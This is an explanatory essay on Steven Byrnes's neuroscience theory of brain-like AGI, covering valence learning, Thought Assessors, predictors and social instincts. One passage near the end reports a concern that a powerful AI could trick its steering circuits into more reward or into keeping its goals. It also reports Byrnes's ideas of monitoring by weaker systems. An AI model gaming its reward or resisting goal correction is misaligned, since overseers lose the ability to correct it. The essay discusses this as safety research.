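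The striatum's learning rule is simple. Let *V* be its estimate at one moment, *V′* its estimate a fraction of a second later, and *r* the valence that innate circuits impose if they override it. The estimate changes in proportion to an error:

| Situation | Error in Byrnes's rule | Error in textbook TD learning |
|---|---|---|
| Innate circuits override the estimate | *r* − *V* | *r* + *V′* − *V* |
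| They accept the estimate | *V′* − *V* | *V′* − *V*, with *r* = 0 |

Textbook TD learning adds the reward to the new estimate, so *V* comes to represent the sum of all future rewards (usually with less weight on distant ones). Byrnes's rule uses either the reward or the new estimate, so *V* comes to represent the next override, however far away it is. He expects the brain uses something between the two rules, closer to his own.

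Byrnes gives the example of a man who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. He gets no warmer for thirty seconds, but he keeps climbing because the striatum's estimate is high and nothing triggers the Steering Subsystem to reject it. When he puts the sweater on, innate circuits register the warmth and override the estimate. The idea of getting the sweater has been in his mind the whole time, so the brain can connect it to the warmth in one step. Without such lasting ideas, learning to plan a holiday a month ahead at 0.3 seconds per step could take around ten million holidays.

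Byrnes's main evidence for the switch is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. This evidence is weak, as he partly concedes, because either rule can imitate the other if reward can depend on the current estimate. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, he writes that he has only run through the basic circuit in his head, not simulated it. A simulation could at least show whether the rule produces stable plans.

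The label "model-based reinforcement learning" is easier to defend, because Byrnes uses it in a minimal sense. A child who touches a hot stove learns to avoid it, and can use knowledge of the world to do so. Hardly anyone would deny that people do this. He accepts that brains probably wouldn't count as reinforcement learners under narrower textbook definitions. His more specific claims, about the switch, the role of the striatum and the innate override, are the ones that could turn out to be wrong.

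### What he probably got wrong about reward

Byrnes doesn't explain in his review what was wrong with the essay's uses of "reward", so the errors have to be inferred. His writing from 2021 and early 2022 is the best guide, because the review predates the corrections he first made in 2024.

| Reward in the 2020 essay | His later view | Was this probably one of the errors? |
|---|---|---|
| An input that generative models predict, like sight or hunger | Separate circuits learn to estimate it | Very likely: he doubted the old view in the 2020 comments |
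| A test of generative models, alongside accuracy | A different mechanism, in other parts of the brain | Very likely: he corrected this in the 2019 post |
| A future payoff that plans aim at | A judgement of the current thought, including its prospects | Likely: he made this point in a comment on the 2021 post |
| The main tool for steering the neocortex | One of several kinds of training signal | Likely: the 2021 post describes the others |

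In the 2024 version of the series, Byrnes uses "reward" to mean the correct value of the critic's estimate at a given moment, which already takes the future into account. People usually think of reward as something that arrives when a plan succeeds. Under Byrnes's definition, walking upstairs to get a sweater can have a high valence before the sweater provides any warmth.

The word "reward" was probably part of the problem. In July 2024 Byrnes changed a label in his main diagram from "Ground-truth value, a.k.a. reward" to "Actual valence", explaining that "reward" was "not wrong, exactly" but had too much baggage. The 2020 essay did match his later views on at least one point about reward signals, since it already allowed different parts of the neocortex to receive different dopamine signals, or none.

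### What the review passes over

The review leaves out how generative models combine, how they pass messages to one another, and how feedback differs from feedforward. Byrnes had suggested that active models settle on a consistent interpretation through something like *belief propagation*, in which linked variables repeatedly adjust one another's probabilities. The links need not form a hierarchy. For example, "it's a bird" makes "it's flying" more likely, and vice versa.

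It is hard to tell how much of this he still endorses. In the series he deliberately leaves out the details of the cortex's learning algorithm, and he had already said in the 2020 comments that he didn't plan to publish some of his ideas about them. There is some evidence that he kept the idea of combining models. In a 2021 comment he argued that a thought must consist of many parts, because people constantly have new thoughts, such as wearing a particular jacket while humming a particular song and thinking about a particular party.

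### The dispute with predictive coding

Byrnes's 2020 account resembled predictive coding and the related *free-energy principle*, the theory that the brain works to minimise surprise. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) calls the principle arguably the most ambitious theory of the brain available, and separates the predictions unique to it from those it shares with predictive coding and other theories.

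At the time, Byrnes distinguished his account from predictive coding in three ways. First, he emphasised many competing models where others wrote of a single prior, though he conceded that this might be a difference of emphasis, because a single probability distribution can combine many different scenarios. Second, he applied his account only to the neocortex and the structures that support it. Third, and most important to him, predictive coding treats as basic principles some things that he thought emerged from the learning algorithm only under certain conditions. In some versions, for example, predicting where one's arm will be is the same as commanding it to move. Byrnes thought this was true only in some parts of the neocortex, in some cases, and after some learning.

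Byrnes's attitude to predictive coding hardened as he separated reward from prediction. In 2021 he wrote that he would now present his 2019 post as a disagreement with predictive coding, though he had originally presented it as a version he liked. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he still accepts that the cortex predicts sensory inputs and learns from its errors. For example, someone who sees a ball fall without bouncing will expect less of a bounce next time. But he points out that this idea isn't distinctive to the free-energy school, since people far from it believe the same thing, and he denies that it describes the whole brain. In his own model, prediction errors can teach the cortex what happens when someone eats, but innate circuits have to make eating attractive.

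*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers him section by section and concludes that none of his arguments is both valid and strong. Its best reply concerns *active inference*, the school's account of action, which represents a goal as a probability distribution over future observations and selects actions that should bring those observations about. This distribution can be separate from beliefs about the present, so a hungry person can aim to find food without believing that the gift box contains any. The wishful-thinking objection therefore doesn't refute active inference, though it does count against Byrnes's own 2020 mechanism.

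*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) defends the free energy principle as a way of modelling physical systems and rejects the charge that its users confuse the model with the thing it describes. On that reading, the principle need not conflict with Byrnes's circuits, since both could describe the same brain. But a researcher who represents hunger as a change in the distribution of preferred observations still has to find out what changes that distribution, and Byrnes's answer is the hypothalamus and brainstem.

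## How innate circuits respond to learned thoughts

In 2020, Byrnes explained why steering is hard with the example of a man who loses a big bet and can't repay a loan shark. The man ought to feel bad, or he may do nothing to protect himself. On Byrnes's account, that feeling depends on innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but only the cortex has learned the concepts of a bet, a debt and a loan shark. Byrnes still thinks this problem is real.

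The cortex learns from scratch, so each person's cortex stores "debt" in a different and partly random set of neurons. Genes therefore can't specify a connection from those neurons to an innate circuit. In *Inner alignment in the brain* (April 2020), Byrnes acknowledged that a concept's rough location may be predictable, since simple visual patterns end up where signals from the eyes arrive. But a connection has to end on particular neurons, and those differ from brain to brain.

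In Byrnes's 2020 solution, the innate circuits have their own senses and can also monitor what the cortex sends out. He has kept both ideas but replaced his explanation of how the monitoring works.

### Separate senses

Byrnes thinks the innate circuits recognise a short, fixed list of things that mattered to our ancestors, such as faces, speech sounds, snakes, great heights and certain tastes. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. In human babies, an innate face detector could turn the eyes towards faces, which would give the cortex more practice with them. It could also reward the cortex for finding faces by itself.

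He defends this claim in the later series by arguing that an innate reaction to a particular sight needs a detector that works the same way in every member of the species and throughout life. Cortical neurons can't serve as that detector if they learn what they represent.

Byrnes has better evidence for some items on the list than for others. For faces, he relies on Mark Johnson's theory that newborns innately tend to look at them, and he considers that theory well established. He admitted that he had no good evidence for spiders, his favourite example. In one study, a person with an intact midbrain visual system but no visual cortex did not react to pictures of spiders. Byrnes objected that the experimenters should have used a moving spider. He may be right, but he gave introspection as his source.

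A commenter doubted that such simple circuits could guide a newborn opossum into its mother's pouch and onto a teat. Byrnes suggested that the animal might only need to follow a smell and turn at random when something blocked its way. He also cited a 1982 study in which rats that had lost their cortex in infancy seemed to suckle normally. The study suggests that rats can suckle without a cortex, but not that the Steering Subsystem is sufficient by itself, because those rats still had other parts of the Learning Subsystem.

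The innate circuits' separate senses can't solve the problem of the lost bet, because a letter from a loan shark produces much the same signals in the superior colliculus as any other sheet of paper. The circuits need information from the cortex.

### Cringing before pain

The cortex influences muscles and hormones, and innate circuits can detect the resulting changes in the body. If people cringe slightly whenever they imagine pain, innate circuits can respond to the thought by detecting the cringe. Byrnes had to explain why imagining pain would make anyone cringe.

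Byrnes first considered whether prediction could explain how a learned thought triggers an innate response. After a few frights, the cortex would predict stress hormones whenever a spider appeared, and in his framework at the time, predicting an output could also produce it. He rejected this explanation because the cortex could instead learn that the hormones come from elsewhere in the brain. That prediction would be just as accurate, but it wouldn't cause the cortex to release any hormones itself. Similarly, a woman who expects a friend to lift her limp arm doesn't start lifting it herself.

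Byrnes therefore added a reward that innate circuits would send to the cortex when they called for a reaction that had already begun. This would favor generative models that included a cringe before pain over models that only predicted the pain. Byrnes thought the cortex used the same models for prediction, memory, imagination and empathy, so the thought of pain would produce a cringe in all four. It would be strong when someone expected pain and much weaker when they only remembered it, imagined it or pictured someone else feeling it.

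In June 2021 he added a note to *Inner alignment in the brain* saying that this was wrong too, and that he thought he had got it right on the third try. He doesn't explain the mistake in that note or in the milder one in the framework essay. In both, he appears to refer readers to *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, where he explains flinching and similar reactions by supervised learning instead.

The likely reason is that reward discards useful information. After a ball hits someone in the face, innate circuits can determine that the person should have flinched a moment earlier. With only a low reward, the cortex would have to learn this by trial and error, whereas a *supervisory signal* specifies the missing output. Byrnes argues that the brain probably evolved to use this more informative signal if it could.

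If reward trained the cringe, the cringe would also be a less reliable sign that the cortex was representing pain, because the cortex would learn to produce it whenever doing so brought reward. Byrnes doesn't give this as his reason, but he later argues that involuntary reactions have their own training signals. People can't salivate or dilate their pupils on command the way they can wiggle a thumb.

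The change also helps explain why he called the essay's diagram misleading. He had based it on a diagram in *Inner alignment in the brain*, in which an arrow ran directly from the neocortex to changes in hormones. He would now draw the arrow from the cortex to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which may or may not carry out the hormonal change the cortex recommends.

It is harder to explain why Byrnes withdrew the depression example, because the correction links to a newer discussion of depression but doesn't itself give a reason. One possible problem with the example is that, in his later theory, the Steering Subsystem already receives an estimate of how good each thought is, so innate circuits don't need to infer a grim outlook.

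### Learning to flinch

Within weeks of publishing his framework, Byrnes noticed that it had no supervised learning of outputs, and he thought that couldn't be right. In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* (October 2020), he wrote that the framework used supervised learning to process inputs and reward to choose outputs, alongside fixed reflexes.

The basic component of his replacement is a *short-term predictor*. It receives context signals, which can include almost anything happening in the brain, and produces one output, such as a command to flinch. A moment later, it receives a supervisory signal that indicates what the output should have been.

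A golfer might hear someone shout "Fore!" and get hit in the face half a second later. The context includes the shout, the sight of another player's swing, the knowledge that he is playing golf, and irrelevant birdsong. The blow triggers an innate circuit, which sends the supervisory signal for flinching. The signal comes too late to avoid this ball, but the predictor can use it to prepare for the next one.

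In the simplest version, the predictor compares how often each context signal comes just before a blow with how often it occurs in general. Suppose a shout comes just before 80% of blows but occurs in only 1% of all moments, while birdsong comes just before 30% of blows and occurs in 30% of all moments. The ratio is 80 for the shout and 1 for the birdsong, so the predictor strengthens its connection from the shout and ignores the birdsong. As a result, the golfer flinches at the next shout, before the ball arrives.

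Genes only have to pair each output with the right supervisory signal, such as blinking with a touch to the eye. A predictor's context includes signals from the cortex, so it can learn to use concepts that didn't exist when the circuit evolved, such as golf. A fixed circuit that made people flinch at fast-approaching objects would have the advantage of working from birth, and Byrnes thinks a brain could have both a fixed circuit and a learned predictor.

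The cortex can help a predictor or work against it. Someone who keeps getting hit by balls might build a radar that beeps when one approaches, which gives the predictor a useful new signal. A woman who enjoys being frightened works against her predictor. After she watches a horror film repeatedly, the predictor learns that nothing dangerous follows and the film stops scaring her, so she buys another one to be frightened again.

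### Fear on a ladder

A flinch requires a forecast only a fraction of a second ahead, but it helps if the stomach starts producing digestive enzymes minutes before a meal. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes gets longer forecasts by connecting a short-term predictor in a loop. Innate circuits usually send the predictor's output back to it as the supervisory signal, but they override that output when better information is available, as in his account of valence.

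In digestion, innate circuits might increase enzyme production if the animal is eating without enough enzymes, and stop it if no food has come for a long time. The predictor adjusts until the upward and downward corrections balance. Its output should then forecast reasonably well whether food is on the way.

Byrnes's most vivid example comes from the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns wanted to join a stage crew but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher told him to stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then suddenly felt fine, and he went on to enjoy working near the ceiling. Byrnes explains it like this:

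| Stage | Predictor's output | Response of innate circuits | Result | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes on the ladder | Strong fear | Accept the output | Terror | None, because the output matches the supervisory signal |
| After about 15 minutes | Strong fear | Override it | Calm | The predictor lowers its output for this context |
| Later climbs | Little fear | Accept the output | Calm | Little or none |

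The context stays much the same while Burns stands there, so the predictor keeps producing fear. Byrnes suggests that innate circuits eventually shut the reaction down because it uses a lot of energy and nothing is happening. He calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation", although he thinks it is right.

Experiments on mice support part of the ladder story. MIT's *Dopamine signals when a fear can be forgotten* reports that dopamine is needed to start unlearning a fear, which fits Byrnes's view that dopamine carries corrections to predictors in the amygdala. But the same laboratory had found that fear and its unlearning involve competing groups of amygdala cells. The original fear may therefore survive alongside the new learning, whereas in the ladder story the brain edits the predictor. In 2021 Byrnes discussed a model that fits these findings better, with separate loops for flinching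 and not flinching. In that model, an animal can learn that caged lions are safe without forgetting that lions are dangerous.

### Thought Assessors

In Byrnes's theory, the Thought Assessors are a large set of these long-term predictors, with separate ones for valence, goosebumps, crying, the release of stress hormones and so on. Genes determine which reactions have an assessor, so nobody has one for a learned concept such as debt. Experience determines what sets each assessor off.

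This lets Byrnes explain the example of the lost bet. When the man thinks about what he owes, his assessors might forecast pain, a racing heart and stress hormones. The Steering Subsystem can combine those forecasts by fixed rules and produce a negative valence, even though it has no representation of a debt. For this to work, the man must already have learned to connect unpaid debts with things his innate circuits can detect, either directly or through a chain of other ideas.

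Shame is harder to explain. Asterisk describes a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. He is in no danger of injury, and his innate circuits have no concept of a scientist or of professional respect. A Thought Assessor can learn to forecast shame only if some innate circuit first produces it and corrects the forecasts. The theory still has to specify what that circuit detects.

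Byrnes now thinks the valence assessor and similar assessors for narrower rewards take up most of the striatum, while dozens to hundreds of assessors for bodily reactions occupy parts of the amygdala and nearby areas. A 1967 experiment offers some support for separate outputs. Electrically stimulating different parts of the amygdala in anaesthetised cats produced sniffing, salivation or aggressive behaviour.

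His theory also needs a separate training signal for each output, and the evidence for that is weaker. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. In mammals, a 2020 study found dopamine neurons that respond to unpleasant events and connect to five regions, four of which Byrnes associates with bodily assessors. The finding fits his proposal but doesn't show that each output has its own signal. He dropped another piece of evidence after Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist, convinced him it had a different explanation. Byrnes says he has no "super-solid evidence either way".

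### Can a predictor learn from its own output?

A commenter on the long-term predictor post objected that the loop could oscillate. If a predictor looks 0.3 seconds ahead and innate circuits keep accepting its output, a constant output will match the supervisory signal, but so will any wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds. The error is zero in both cases, so training wouldn't prevent a person's fear from switching on and off about three times a second.

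Byrnes agreed that the wave would have zero error. But he argued that a predictor calculates its output from the context and the strength of its connections, so if neither changes, the output can't change either. The commenter replied that real neurons can fire rhythmically even when their input is constant.

The commenter also thought that overrides might be too rare to teach the predictor much. If they lasted one second a week, the predictor would learn from them for less than two seconds in every million. Each correction would then need a large effect, and large corrections can make a feedback loop unstable.

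Byrnes replied that overrides may provide more training than this suggests. Burns probably stayed on the ladder for at least five or ten seconds after he calmed down, and his hippocampus could have replayed the experience many times. Byrnes also pointed out that slow learning can still produce fast reactions, as when someone gradually learns over many golf games to flinch quickly. The commenter objected that people learn from far fewer examples than slow learning would require, and put their own lifetime total of flinches below 10,000. Byrnes then suggested that the brain could mark a connection for change immediately but take 20 minutes or so to alter it.

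His replies make the loop plausible, but they depend on details the simple model leaves out, such as memory replay and delayed changes to connections. The objection about waves is a problem specifically for long-term predictors, since a flinch predictor that gets its supervisory signal from an actual blow isn't training on its own output.

### Social instincts and reward functions

Byrnes still thinks researchers should study the innate circuits before they work out the cortex's learning algorithm. In 2020 he expected these circuits to follow a long list of separate rules, each simple enough for a programmer to implement. He thought the hard part would be finding the rules, because few people were looking for them and methods that record from the scalp or the surface of the brain don't reach deep enough.

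Social instincts are especially hard to explain. In 2021 Byrnes challenged readers to write down the part of the human reward function (the rule that determines reward) that produces jealousy, using only information available to the hypothalamus and brainstem. He had earlier suggested, in *Inner alignment in the brain*, that a circuit might respond when a strong prediction of low reward alternates with a weak prediction of high reward. The result would be jealousy if the weak prediction came from imagining someone else's good fortune, and the pain of losing something if it came from a memory. He couldn't see how innate circuits would distinguish the two, so he suggested that they might not.

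Byrnes's November 2024 sketch of human social instincts builds on Thought Assessors. Innate detectors for other people could train one of these predictors to respond even to the thought of someone who isn't there. Together with predictions of what that person feels, this response could let innate circuits make the person's happiness or suffering matter to us. The proposal gives researchers a more specific target than a general "empathy circuit", but they would still have to find the detectors and the rules for combining their signals.

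In 2025 Byrnes called for a field of reward function design to work out which rewards would give an AI system good motives. The January 2026 revision of his series presents this as an unsolved problem for brain-like AGI. Programmers could put anything into the AGI's reward function, but nobody knows what would make it care whether people live or die.

In the revision, Byrnes also argues that desires for friendship and justice ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem, as hunger does. He points out that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward, would never start fighting for justice if its reward were always zero. This shows that such a learner needs some source of motivation, but not that friendship has its own innate reward. More relevant evidence comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant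 and increase social contact when the animals reunite.

Copying the human arrangement might not be safe even if researchers understood it. A commenter on *Inner alignment in the brain* worried that a much stronger cortex could trick the innate circuits into giving it more reward or not changing its goals. Byrnes agreed this would happen by default. He suggested using weaker AI systems with good monitoring tools to steer stronger ones, or giving the system a motive not to undermine its own steering, but he wasn't confident either would work.

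### Marblestone's endorsement and other views

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk article, is the theory's most prominent endorser. He agrees that neuroscience could help AI alignment by explaining how the Steering Subsystem trains the rest of the brain, and he thinks AI researchers have neglected the choice of training signals. He knows the subject well but isn't wholly independent, because Byrnes drew on Marblestone's 2016 work and thanked him for suggestions on the 2021 dopamine post.

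Marblestone also points to a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. The model starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. It uses this detector to learn what hands look like, then uses hands and faces to learn where people are looking. The model shows that a crude innate signal can teach a more sophisticated concept, though it deals with vision rather than shame or friendship.

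Byrnes calls the details "far from validated". He thinks researchers would need large brain-mapping projects to test them properly, and that useful results would probably take more than a few years. He also accepts that if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, the theory will have little to offer AI safety.

In *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that categories such as "anger" group together many different bodily states, and that people learn these categories as they learn other concepts. Byrnes accepts this and assigns emotion concepts to the cortex, but he also proposes dozens or hundreds of innate reactions beneath them. He expected Barrett to disagree strongly with most of his account, and he wasn't sure whether she believed in such reactions.
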